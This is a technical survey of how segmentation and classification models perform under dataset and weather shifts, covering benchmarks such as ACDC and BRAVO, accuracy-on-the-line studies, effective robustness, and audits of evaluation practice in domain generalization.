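A more informative design holds some of the causes fixed. Zendel and colleagues trained one network on the Cityscapes images and, separately, on a similar number of images from Mapillary Vistas. On WildDash's ordinary test images, the Cityscapes version scored 15.4 and the Mapillary version 27.4. Training on all the public Mapillary images, about six times as many, added only 2.4 points. So the variety of the training images mattered much more than their number, at least for a target dataset that itself mixes images from around the world.

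They also tried to attribute losses to single hazards. An annotator marks each hazard in each image as absent, slight or severe, and the WildDash website gives a formula that, apart from its sign, is

impact = 1 − min(slight, severe) / max(absent, slight)

where each word stands for the mIoU on those images. For overexposure, the three scores of the best model were 32.2, 23.5 and 17.0, which gives an impact of 0.47. For blur they were 31.0, 28.6 and 32.8. The most blurred images scored highest, yet the impact comes out at 0.08. The formula compares the worse of two scores with the better of two, so random variation alone tends to produce a positive impact. There is a lot of variation when 141 images are divided by severity. The small impacts in the table are therefore not evidence of anything.

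Yu and colleagues varied the time of day within BDD100K. They trained object detectors on 30,000 images of each kind and measured average precision:

| Training images | Daytime test images | Other test images |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Other (mostly night) | 25.9 | 25.3 |

The detector trained on daytime images scores 7 points lower on night images, which Yu and colleagues interpret as a large difference between domains. But a detector trained on night images scores only 25.3 on the same images, 1.7 points more than the daytime detector. Unfamiliarity therefore accounts for 1.7 of the 7 points, and the rest seems to come from night images being harder for any detector. The detector trained on city streets scores 3 points lower on other roads, but that drop can't be due to unfamiliarity, because it still did better on those roads (26.5) than the detector trained on them (24.3).

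The *ACDC* team did the equivalent for segmentation. They trained DeepLabV3+ separately on each of the four conditions, with about 400 images each, and compared the results with a version trained on Cityscapes:

| Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC, fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC, night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
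| ACDC, rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC, snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

In rain, the Cityscapes model is 23.5 points behind the model trained on rain. This gap may not be an effect of rain itself, because the model trained on snow, which has also seen no rain images from ACDC, is only 4.2 points behind. Its advantage over the Cityscapes model must come from something that ACDC's snow and rain images share. That could be grey light and wet roads, but it could equally be Swiss streets, the camera or the annotators' habits. Even the model trained on night images beats the Cityscapes model in rain.

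ACDC has labels for 1,503 of its clear images, so the effect of weather can be separated from the effect of other differences between the datasets. If a model trained on Cityscapes scored 60 on ACDC's clear images and 50 on its rainy ones, we could attribute about 10 points to the rain and the rest of the drop from its Cityscapes score to the change of dataset. The separation would be imperfect because the camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but not in the other recordings, so the glass may cause part of the drop in rain.

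The ACDC paper also concludes from this table that what a model learns at night carries over to other conditions better than the reverse, but the difference is too small to support this once scores are adjusted for the difficulty of each condition. Although the raw scores fit the conclusion, night images seem to be harder in themselves. The model trained at night scores only 59.2 on them, while each of the others scores at least 68.7 on its own condition. Comparing each score with that of the model trained on the condition being tested is therefore fairer. By that measure, the night model falls short by an average of 16.3 points in the other three conditions, and the other three models fall short by an average of 17.6 points at night.

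Another approach is to keep the place and camera fixed. For *Automated Evaluation of Semantic Segmentation Robustness for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Berrio and colleagues (2018) drove the same route around the University of Sydney every week for six months. To avoid labelling all the images by hand, they located the road surface with a laser scanner, which shadows and glare hardly affect. They found that performance varied with weather, shadows and camera settings. The method checks only the road class, and building work on the campus changed parts of the route, but the variation can't be due to differences between countries' streets. IIIT Hyderabad, where several of IDD's makers work, has published 5,000 bad-weather images from similarly unstructured roads. Together with IDD, these images could help separate the effect of weather from that of Indian streets.

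### When the cause was the size of the cars

A useful example of separating causes comes from 3D object detection, where a model draws a three-dimensional box around each car. In *Train in Germany, Test in the USA*, Yan Wang, Xiangyu Chen and colleagues (2020) found that detectors trained on KITTI, which was collected in Germany, did far worse on American datasets. The possible causes included differences in laser scanners, roads and weather.

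The researchers kept each predicted box's position and orientation but replaced its size with the car's true size. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, because the detectors had found many of the American cars but drawn boxes sized for German ones.

An example with invented sizes shows why this lowers scores so much. Suppose a detector predicts a box of 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5 metres, or 9.4 cubic metres, centred exactly on a car of 4.7 × 1.9 × 1.7 metres, or 15.2 cubic metres. The box lies inside the car's true outline, so the IoU is 9.4/15.2, or 0.62. With the usual threshold of 0.7, the prediction counts as a false detection and the car as missed. At a threshold of 0.5, the prediction would count as correct.

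The researchers enlarged the cars in the German training data, including the laser points on them, by the average difference in size and continued training. They needed no labelled American scenes for this, only the average size of an American car. Nobody could have told from the cross-dataset scores alone that much of the apparent general failure in a new country came from a measurable difference in car size, made worse by a strict scoring rule.

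### The BRAVO challenge

*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition that combined many kinds of shift into one score. It had six test subsets. Two of them, ACDC and a set of road scenes with unusual objects, contain real images. The other four are Cityscapes validation images with added raindrops (500 images), lens flare (308) or unfamiliar objects (656), or with replaced backgrounds (329). In the main track, competitors could use only Cityscapes as labelled training data.

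The organisers computed two scores. The semantic score combines mIoU with five measures of whether the model is confident about the pixels it gets right and unsure about those it gets wrong. The other score, for unknown objects, measures whether the model is unsure about things that belong to none of its classes. Both are harmonic means, and so is the final index:

BRAVO index = 2 × semantic × unknown / (semantic + unknown)

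A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so it penalizes a model that is good at only one thing. Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024), in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, list 18 entries, including these:

| Entry | mIoU | Semantic | Unknown objects | Index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large, simple decoder | 76.7 | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 | 1 |
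| DINOv2, small, simple decoder | 66.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 5 |
| PixOOD YOLO | 43.6 | 57.1 | 83.5 | 67.8 | 6 |
| DINOv2, giant, Mask2Former decoder | 78.2 | 49.7 | 92.1 | 64.5 | 7 |
| SegFormer-B5 (baseline) | 67.4 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 47.1 | 15 |
| Physically Feasible Semantic Segmentation | 67.4 | 66.3 | 22.5 | 33.6 | 18 |

The entry with the best mIoU and the best score for unknown objects came seventh, behind one that labels the images far less accurately. It would have come fifth with an ordinary average of the two scores. The last entry in the table would have placed eighth on the semantic score alone. Across all submissions, the correlation between the two scores was −0.05, so the index combines two almost unrelated abilities, and the ranking depends on how it weights them.

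One component of the semantic score puts accurate models at a disadvantage. It measures how well low confidence identifies the wrong pixels, as the area under a precision-recall curve. A model that assigns confidence at random gets an area equal to its share of wrong pixels, which is 0.30 if 30% are wrong and 0.05 if 5% are. The seventh-placed entry scores 23.2 on this measure, while a much less accurate network, with an mIoU of 44.9, scores 54.7. Kerssies and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that errors are harder to identify when there are fewer of them.

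The mixture of real and altered images also affects the ranking. Four of the five subsets behind the semantic score are altered Cityscapes images, which share their streets, camera and annotators with the training data. An entry called "Model selection" beat every DINOv2 entry on the raindrop, flare and replaced-background subsets, by up to 4.5 points, so a challenge with only the altered weather would have had a different winner. On ACDC, the only one of the five with real bad weather, the best DINOv2 entry led "Model selection" by 2.8 points.

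The results clearly favoured foundation models. The winning entry added a single linear layer to DINOv2, a foundation model pretrained on a large and varied collection of images, and trained the whole network on Cityscapes. The best evidence that pretraining made the difference is the winning team's control, a network the same size as the small DINOv2 but pretrained only on ImageNet. It had an mIoU of 44.9, against 66.5 for the small DINOv2.

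Vu and colleagues were surprised that a second track, which allowed training on up to seven datasets, produced no better results; its winner had an index of 62.6. This is weak evidence that extra datasets don't help, because the tracks had different entries and the DINOv2 design that won the first track is not among the second track's listed results. Zendel and colleagues, who kept the network fixed, found a gain of 12 points from more varied training images. The DINOv2 design's winning margin is also uncertain. The organisers put it at 16.7 points, but they list only each team's best submission, and their list leaves out PixOOD YOLO. Kerssies and colleagues put the margin at 10.1 points.

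### Can a network tell the datasets apart?

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros proposed a test of how different image datasets are from one another. They trained a classifier to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing.

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He (2024) repeated the test with a modern network and three huge collections of web images that were meant to be diverse. The network identified which collection a new image came from with 84.7% accuracy, compared with about 45% for people and 33% for guessing. As a control, Liu and He drew three samples from one collection and treated them as separate datasets. The network could memorize which sample each training image belonged to, but it did no better than guessing on new images. The real collections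 therefore differ in general patterns that the network can learn.

One can turn such a classifier into a distance. Give it equal numbers of images from two datasets, and let ε be its error on held-out images. The proxy distance is

d = 2(1 − 2ε)

A classifier that performs at chance has ε = 0.5, so d = 0. With ε = 0.05 the distance is 1.8, and a perfect classifier gives the maximum of 2. The other common choice is a distance between image features, such as FID.

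The proxy distance comes from a theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It covers tasks with two possible labels. Let err_S(h) and err_T(h) be the error rates of a model h on the source and target data. Let dis_S(h, h′) and dis_T(h, h′) be how often two models disagree there, and let D be twice the largest possible gap between dis_S and dis_T over all pairs of models. Finally, let h* be the model with the lowest sum of source and target errors, and call that sum λ. Then

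err_T(h) ≤ err_T(h*) + dis_T(h, h*)

≤ err_T(h*) + dis_S(h, h*) + D/2

≤ err_T(h*) + err_S(h*) + err_S(h) + D/2

= err_S(h) + D/2 + λ

The first line holds because h can only be wrong where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The second line replaces disagreement on the target with disagreement on the source plus D/2, because the two disagreements differ by at most D/2. The third line holds because two models can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong.

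Researchers often substitute the proxy distance for D, which is hard to compute. For a model with a source error of 5% and a distance of 1.8, the upper bound on target error is 0.05 + 1.8/2 + λ, which is at least 95%. This bound is correct but too high to be useful. Street-scene datasets are usually easy to tell apart, so the bound will rarely be informative for them.

### Where distance and difficulty part

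The proxy distance d can be large because of a difference that barely affects a model's performance. If a faulty camera turned the top left pixel of every image black, a classifier could identify that camera's images without error, so d would be 2, but the fault would barely affect a segmentation model. Real datasets have subtler signatures that can identify them, such as image compression or the bonnet of the recording car. D is less sensitive to these signatures than d, because a signature only increases D if two models disagree more often when it is present.

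The distance can also be zero when the score falls. A network scored about 2.4 points lower because of differences between the two sets of COCO labels that Zimmermann and colleagues compared, although the images were identical and no classifier could distinguish them. In the theorem, this loss is part of λ, which can't be measured without target labels. FID doesn't use labels either, and it could also miss a change in a rare class. If every bus in a target city were of an unfamiliar type, the average features of the images would hardly change, but mIoU over the 19 Cityscapes classes could fall by up to 5.3 points.

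A single distance also cannot describe transfer in both directions. The distance between Cityscapes and IDD is the same either way, but the models fell short by 36 points in one direction and 27 in the other. In ACDC, the fog model was 18.5 points short at night, and the night model was 10.2 points short in fog. Ranking shifts by how far a baseline model's score drops does measure transfer performance, but it requires labels, and the ranking may depend on the baseline.

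High accuracy at identifying which dataset an image came from proves that the datasets differ, but not that either is biased in a harmful way. Perfectly representative samples of German and Indian streets would be easy to tell apart. Datasets that are easy to tell apart can also lead to the same conclusions. A network distinguished ImageNot from ImageNet with 97% accuracy, which corresponds to a proxy distance of 1.88, yet the ranking of network designs was the same on both.

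The cues the classifier uses matter more than its accuracy. Liu and He found that the classifier still did much better than guessing after they added noise or blur to the images, which suggests that it did not rely only on fine traces of the camera or file format. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Boya Zeng, Yida Yin and Zhuang Liu (2024) reduced images from the same three collections to simpler forms, such as outlines or segmentation maps, and trained a new classifier on each form. Segmentation maps contain no colour, texture or camera noise, but the classifier trained on them still identified the source far more often than chance. The collections therefore differ in which objects they show and how these are arranged. Running the same test on the reference label maps of two street datasets, after converting them to one class list, would show whether the datasets differ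 in layout, class frequencies or labelling rules as well as in appearance.

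## Comparing many models: does the in-domain score predict the shifted one?

A developer can't use the distance between two datasets to predict how much a particular model's score will drop. To find that out, researchers score many models on both test sets and plot each model as a point, with its in-domain score on one axis and its shifted score on the other. If the points lie close to a line, the in-domain score predicts the shifted one, and a developer can choose a model using in-domain images alone.

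### Points on a line

Miller and Taori's team did this on a large scale. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, mostly for image classification. They plotted Φ⁻¹(accuracy) instead of plain accuracy, the same scale on which strong and weak CIFAR-10 models lost equal amounts on the rebuilt test set. R² is the share of the variation in shifted scores that the fitted line accounts for:

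| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, with pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Other cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Other cameras | 0.536 |
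| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue slides | Another hospital | 0.40 |

Where the models' scores fell close to a line, training a model for longer, changing the settings or using more of the same data moved its scores along the line but not away from it. On the tissue slides, the scores hardly formed a line. Models with 95% accuracy in-domain scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the other hospital.

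Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why a line might appear. Two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, have normally distributed features with mean yμ and standard deviation σ. The shift changes μ to aμ + bΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and changes σ to cσ. A linear classifier with weights θ then satisfies

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (a/c) Φ⁻¹(in-domain accuracy) + (b/(cσ)) (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖

With many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ that doesn't depend on it, so the last term nearly vanishes and all models fall on one line with slope a/c. If a/c is 0.7, a model with 95% in-domain accuracy gets about 88% on the shifted data, and one with 80% gets about 72%. Pretraining on other data can break the pattern, because that data may contain information about Δ.

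### Effective robustness depends on the line

If most models follow a line, a natural measure of robustness is how far a model rises above it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* writes this effective robustness as

ρ = shifted score − β(in-domain score)

where β is the line fitted to models without any special robustness training. Suppose β(x) = 0.8x − 6. A model that scores 80 in-domain should score 58 on the shifted data, so if it scores 63, its ρ is 5.

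The paper fitted β to 78 ordinary ImageNet models. Among accurate models, those clearly above the line had mostly trained on much more data, and their lead was small, at 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 for several trained on a billion Instagram images. A network trained on 300 million images from Google was slightly below the line.

A positive ρ doesn't make a model useful. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes designed to fool a model) had an average ρ of 6.7 on a test of small changes between video frames. But they were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary models they were based on. Their ρ was positive because their in-domain accuracy had fallen even more.

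The value of ρ also depends on which models are used to fit the line. If a different collection had given β(x) = 0.8x − 2, the model in the example would have a ρ of 1 instead of 5. Leakage can also lower ρ. If shared streets raised the in-domain score from 80 to 85 and the original line still applied, the expected shifted score would be 62 and ρ would again be 1.

The choice of in-domain test set can matter even more. Varma and colleagues' network trained on Indian streets scored 49 on Cityscapes and 70 on IDD, while the one trained on Cityscapes scored 76 and 34. If we called Cityscapes "in-domain" for both, the network trained on Indian streets would look very robust, because its score would rise from 49 to 70 under the shift. The correct label is obvious for these two networks, but much less clear for a network pretrained on images from all over the web.

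The choice of scoring rule alone can change a model's position on the horizontal axis. *Backbone Matters* (2026) compares 52 segmentation models on BDD100K. The model with the lowest loss, which training minimizes, has an mIoU of 42.9, while the model with the second-lowest loss has the best mIoU, 62.6.

### How a split can hide the relation

The wildlife-camera data directly test how dataset construction affects the line. These cameras take pictures in bursts. An early version of the dataset split the pictures from the training cameras at random, so some in-domain test images came from the same burst as a training image. A later version split them by date. Both versions measured shifted performance on cameras not used in training.

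With the random split, Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation between the two scores. The pretrained models had similar high scores in-domain but very different scores on new cameras, so they formed an almost vertical line when plotted. A few training settings also differed, but the researchers are confident that the split was the main cause. Someone who had only this leaky split might have concluded that in-domain performance barely predicts performance elsewhere.

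Near-copies within a test set also weaken the relation. Miller and colleagues filled a test set of 10,000 images with altered copies of a much smaller number of CIFAR-10 cat and airplane images, then did the same with images from a rebuilt version of the dataset. R² was 0.66 when the copies came from very few originals and 0.94 when they came from hundreds. Near-copies in the training data weakened the relation much less. A street-scene test set with thousands of frames from a few drives could therefore produce a scattered plot even if the underlying relation were tight.

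Pretrained models also help explain the drop on rebuilt test sets. Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without training them on it. These models lost less accuracy on the rebuilt images than the CIFAR-10 line predicts, but they still lost some. This suggests that part of the usual drop comes from training on CIFAR-10 and part from the new images being harder for current models.

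### Cityscapes models in India and in bad weather

In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) took 17 segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and tested them on IDD and ACDC. (The later study of generated test images has the same main title but different authors.) The older models use ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks. Most of the newer ones use transformers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other directly.

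Two of the transformer models, SETR and Segmenter, were hardly better than the ResNet baselines on Cityscapes but among the best on ACDC. Results that de Jorge and colleagues give for four networks show how large the difference can be:

| Network | Cityscapes | IDD | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (a variant called BiT) | 76.4 | 57.5 | 47.5 |
| Segmenter | 76.2 | 62.0 | 63.2 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9 | 62.5 | 59.4 |
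| ConvNeXt-B | 80.4 | 64.1 | 58.8 |

Segmenter and the ResNet are tied on Cityscapes and 16 points apart on ACDC. SegFormer leads Segmenter by almost 5 points on Cityscapes and trails it by almost 4 on ACDC. The advantage on ACDC isn't exclusive to transformers, because ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design changes borrowed from transformers, shares it. More pretraining doesn't seem to explain the advantage, since using a much larger version of ImageNet raised ConvNeXt's ACDC score by 1.8 points and lowered the ResNet's by 0.8.

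De Jorge and colleagues report that error (100 minus mIoU) roughly doubled from Cityscapes to ACDC for the newer models and tripled for the ResNet baselines. They measured every model's error relative to that of the best model on Cityscapes, so the tripling partly reflects the baselines' higher error on Cityscapes. The ResNet-50 in the table has an error of 23.6 on Cityscapes and 52.5 on ACDC, which is 2.2 times its own Cityscapes error but 2.7 times ConvNeXt-B's.

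They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is right about 70% of the pixels to which it assigns 90% confidence, the gap for those pixels is 20 points. On ACDC, calibration error was about 16 to 22 points for all models, old and new, roughly forty times the error of the best-calibrated model on Cityscapes. Segmenter's own error rose from 0.8 to 18.6 points, or 22-fold, and SegFormer-B5's from 1.9 to 21.4, or 11-fold. The standard correction, which rescales all of a model's outputs by a single factor chosen on Cityscapes images, helped only slightly. A small network that chooses a separate factor for each pixel did better, especially under strong shifts.

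The paper concludes that newer models' advantage grows with the severity of the shift. But it defines severity by how much performance two ResNet baselines lose, and this definition partly produces the result. A dataset on which the ResNets do especially badly leaves other models more room to beat them. Segmenter scores slightly higher on ACDC than on IDD, so ranking these two shifts by Segmenter's losses would reverse their order.

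### Do newer models still follow one line?

More recent comparisons suggest that in-domain scores don't reliably predict scores under shift, although better models still tend to do better. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports only "some correlation" between ordinary scores and scores under the worst corruption. Models whose backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) is a transformer hold up significantly better than those with a convolutional backbone. The correlation also depends on the condition. For the 40 models in the study of generated test images, ordinary Cityscapes scores predicted scores in real fog much better than scores at night.

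A smaller comparison lets us see how the choice of models changes the line. Landgraf and Ulrich (2026), in *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, trained six networks on Cityscapes with and without CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image, labels included, into another. They tested them on Cityscapes images with simulated fog. These are the mIoU scores for clean images and the densest fog:

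| Network | Clean | Clean, with CutMix | Fog | Fog, with CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-34 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 56.8 | 56.7 |
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 58.5 | 56.5 |
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-152 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 57.3 | 60.5 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 65.8 | 68.8 | 47.0 | 46.7 |
| SegFormer-B3 | 75.9 | 77.1 | 64.1 | 64.2 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 78.8 | 77.3 | 67.5 | 66.7 |

For SegFormer-B3 without CutMix, a straight line fitted to the six DeepLabV3+ results predicts 57.8 in fog, so the model's effective robustness is 6.3 points. A line fitted to the six SegFormer results predicts 62.9, which reduces it to 1.2. Both numbers are correct. The first is larger because SegFormers handle this fog better than DeepLabV3+ does, and the second is small because B3 is a fairly typical SegFormer.

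R² also depends on the range of models compared. It is 0.80 over all twelve results but falls to 0.53 without the two from SegFormer-B0, by far the weakest network. Including a few poor models can therefore make in-domain scores look like a good guide, even when they are mediocre for choosing among the good models.

Semi-supervised training adds unlabelled images to a small labelled set. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich, 2025) compared a semi-supervised method, UniMatchV2, with ordinary training of the same kind of network, using an eighth of the Cityscapes labels. With the larger of two backbones, UniMatchV2 had the higher mIoU both on clean images (84.0 against 82.9) and in simulated fog and rain. But it flagged barely more than 60% of its wrong pixels as uncertain, meaning above the median uncertainty for their image, compared with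 about 85% for ordinary training. The in-domain mIoU therefore predicted which model was more accurate in bad weather, but not which was better at flagging its errors.

### Can a better in-domain score mean a worse shifted one?

In principle, a model with a higher in-domain score can have a lower shifted one. If cows stand on grass in the training data and on sand in the shifted data, a model that relies on the grass will do better in-domain and worse on the shifted data. Researchers call such a cue a spurious correlation. However, a large study by Wenzel and colleagues found no inverse relations between the two scores across many datasets.

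Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies chose their models too narrowly. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks pretrained on the tissue slides, producing 1,000 classifiers with ordinary training and another 24,000 with a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. Within a single pretrained network, classifiers with higher in-domain accuracy often did worse at the new hospital. The effect was small among the ordinary classifiers but obvious among the diverse ones.

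When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten rounds and pooled all ten networks, the inverse pattern disappeared, leaving the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. This is convincing evidence that the choice of models can hide an inverse relation. The tissue data are unusual, though, because the shifted test set has only ten slides, all from one hospital. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets, so the small number of slides can't be the whole explanation.

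Label errors can also reverse the relation between in-domain and shifted accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label, and they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that had memorized every training label, those with better in-domain accuracy did worse on the shifted data. The relation was positive without the label noise, and positive but weaker when training stopped before the networks had memorized the noise.

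Their explanation is that a model has to use irrelevant details to memorize a wrong label, and a shift can turn those details against it. Suppose a linear classifier gives m irrelevant features weights between τ and M in size. The shift pushes against these weights by γ on average, with random variation σ, and the classifier's scores for examples it assigns to the positive class are at most C. If mτγ is at least C, the probability that the shift flips such a decision is at least

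1 − exp(−m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²))

With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, this minimum is 22% for 50 irrelevant features and 99% for 100. More training data can make things worse, because at the same label error rate a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorize.

This probably does not happen on Cityscapes, where two annotators disagreed on about 2% of the pixels outside void regions. The experiment needed far more noise than that, as well as a misleading clue and complete memorization. But the experiment does show that a tight line on one benchmark does not guarantee a tight line on a noisier one.

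### Mild shifts and mixed test sets

Another reply is that the line reflects the benchmarks more than the models. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that popular benchmarks show the line because they don't contain the harmful changes in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) gives this some support by finding that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated. On this view, a tight line is a reason to look for a harder test set, but a developer whose real conditions differ only mildly from the training data can still rely on the line.

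Pooling can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for groups of images on which models with higher in-domain accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. The search used thousands of trained models and separated such images from ones that are simply hard to classify, according to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*.

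A search like this can find an inverse relation by chance, because it picks images on which the better models happened to fail. The groups need to have something in common, and Salaudeen and colleagues say they do. The relation should also hold for models that were not used in the search. For street scenes, a good first step would be to plot ACDC's four conditions separately, because a model that scores above the line in fog and below it at night could fall right on the line when the conditions are combined.

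### What published models have in common

Published models are not independent samples of all possible models, because many share a backbone and pretraining images, and their developers mostly selected them for high in-domain scores. Forty models built on a few backbones therefore provide much less evidence than forty unrelated ones. With 40 independent models, the 95% interval for the 0.78 correlation between clean and real-fog scores would be about 0.62 to 0.88. If the 40 models provided only as much evidence as eight independent ones (an invented figure), the interval would be about 0.17 to 0.96.

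Shared pretraining can also create the correlation. If a better backbone raises both scores, they will correlate across models even if further tuning on Cityscapes doesn't improve the bad-weather score. To find out what tuning does, one has to change how a single network is trained and measure both scores again.

Landgraf and Ulrich's table allows a rough version of this test. CutMix raised SegFormer-B0's clean score by 3 points. The line through the SegFormer results has a slope of 1.8, so it predicts a gain of 5.4 points in dense fog, but the fog score fell by 0.3. For DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-152, CutMix added 1.2 points on clean images and 3.2 in fog. Each result comes from a single checkpoint, and some of the differences are probably noise. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether a gain on clean images carries over to fog for a given network.

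## Audits of how segmentation papers choose and compare models

Developers usually select models by their in-domain scores, but researchers proposing a way to make models more robust may be tempted to select by scores on shifted data. If they use the target dataset's labels to do this, the result overstates how well the method works on data nobody could prepare for. Auditors can't detect this from the shifted score alone, so they look at which images the researchers used to choose their model and what the researchers compared it with.

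### From a video game to real streets

In domain generalization, researchers train a model on source data alone and test it on separate target datasets. For street scenes, the source is usually GTA5, a set of 24,966 images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, or SYNTHIA, a set of 9,400 simulated images. Csurka and colleagues explain that rendered images are appealing because a graphics program can produce almost unlimited labelled data.

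The researchers then report mIoU on the public validation sets of Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas, along with the average of the three. A class mapping reduces every dataset to the 19 Cityscapes classes, or to 16 for models trained on SYNTHIA. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025), who compare more than 40 methods in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, value this protocol because it makes results easy to compare.

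The protocol's weakness is that it tests models on the validation sets, which exist for choosing between versions of a model. Their labels are public, so a developer can check the target scores at any time, and the protocol provides no other images for making that choice.

### Where target labels slip in

During training, developers save successive versions of a network, called checkpoints. If they choose the checkpoint, learning rate or augmentation strength that scores best on Cityscapes, they are using the Cityscapes labels, even if the network never trained on a Cityscapes image.

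Developers can also choose a different checkpoint for each target. Here is an invented example:

| | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 41 | 34 | 36 | 37 |
| Checkpoint B | 36 | 38 | 37 | 37 |
| Checkpoint C | 38 | 35 | 41 | 38 |
| Best for each target | 41 | 38 | 41 | 40 |

A paper that used the last row would report an average of 40, although no single model scores above 38. That average combines scores from different checkpoints, but a car driving through several countries can't switch checkpoints to suit each street.

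Training a model several times gives developers more versions to choose from. Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, applied the styles of paintings to GTA5 images and trained each variant three times. In one experiment, the Cityscapes score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across the three runs. With that much variation, reporting the best of three runs would raise the reported score by about 1.4 points on average.

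### Four rules and an audit

Bahmani, Hahn and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Self-adaptation*, reviewed how earlier papers on domain generalization for segmentation had evaluated their methods. They proposed four rules:

1. Test on several target datasets.
2. Use a single model for all of them.
3. Do not use test images to select the model.
4. State which validation set you used.

They found that no earlier work had followed all four. The methods IBN-Net, ASG and CSG had only been tested on Cityscapes, whose images come from one camera setup and mostly one country. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Randomization and Pyramid Consistency*, tested their method, DRPC, on three targets but selected a separate model for each, using a different validation set each time. The settings of another method, FSDR, were tuned on the target datasets.

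The audit would be more convincing with a checklist of the rules for each paper. Bahmani and colleagues list the source and target datasets of ten earlier methods, seven of which had three targets. For the other rules, they give only named cases and a general verdict.

An experiment in the same paper shows why the first rule matters. Many networks rescale their internal signals using averages from the training images. When Bahmani and colleagues used averages from the test image instead, a network trained on GTA5 improved from 31.0 to 37.7 on Cityscapes but fell from 32.8 to 30.9 on IDD, the dataset of Indian streets. A paper that tested only on Cityscapes would have reported a clear success. The choice of training data can also lead to unexpected drops on particular test sets. *RealDriveSim* (2025), a comparison of synthetic datasets, reports that the scores of models trained on the Synscapes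 dataset drop sharply on BDD100K.

For their own method, Bahmani and colleagues imagined a supplier who doesn't know where customers will use the model. They trained on GTA5 or SYNTHIA, chose all settings on the WildDash validation set, and tested one model on Cityscapes, BDD100K and IDD. They chose IDD over Mapillary for the main test because Mapillary doesn't disclose where each picture was taken.

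This follows all four rules, but it requires some labelled real images, which are not allowed under a strict reading of domain generalization. WildDash's photographs also probably resemble the targets more than GTA5's images do, which helps in choosing a model but makes the test slightly easier. The original WildDash validation set has only 70 images, too few to reliably distinguish between settings that perform almost equally well.

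### The baseline decides the gain

Most papers also report a baseline, the score of the same network after ordinary training on the source data. Bahmani and colleagues collected these scores and found large differences. The table shows some of their results for networks with a ResNet-50 backbone, trained on GTA5 and tested on Cityscapes:

| Method | Baseline | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
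| ASG | 25.88 | 29.65 | 3.77 |
| CSG | 25.88 | 35.27 | 9.39 |
| GCISG | 26.67 | 39.01 | 12.34 |
| SAN-SAW | 29.32 | 39.75 | 10.43 |
| Self-adaptation (Bahmani and colleagues) | 30.95 | 45.13 | 14.18 |
| DRPC | 32.45 | 37.42 | 4.97 |
| WildNet | 35.16 | 44.62 | 9.46 |

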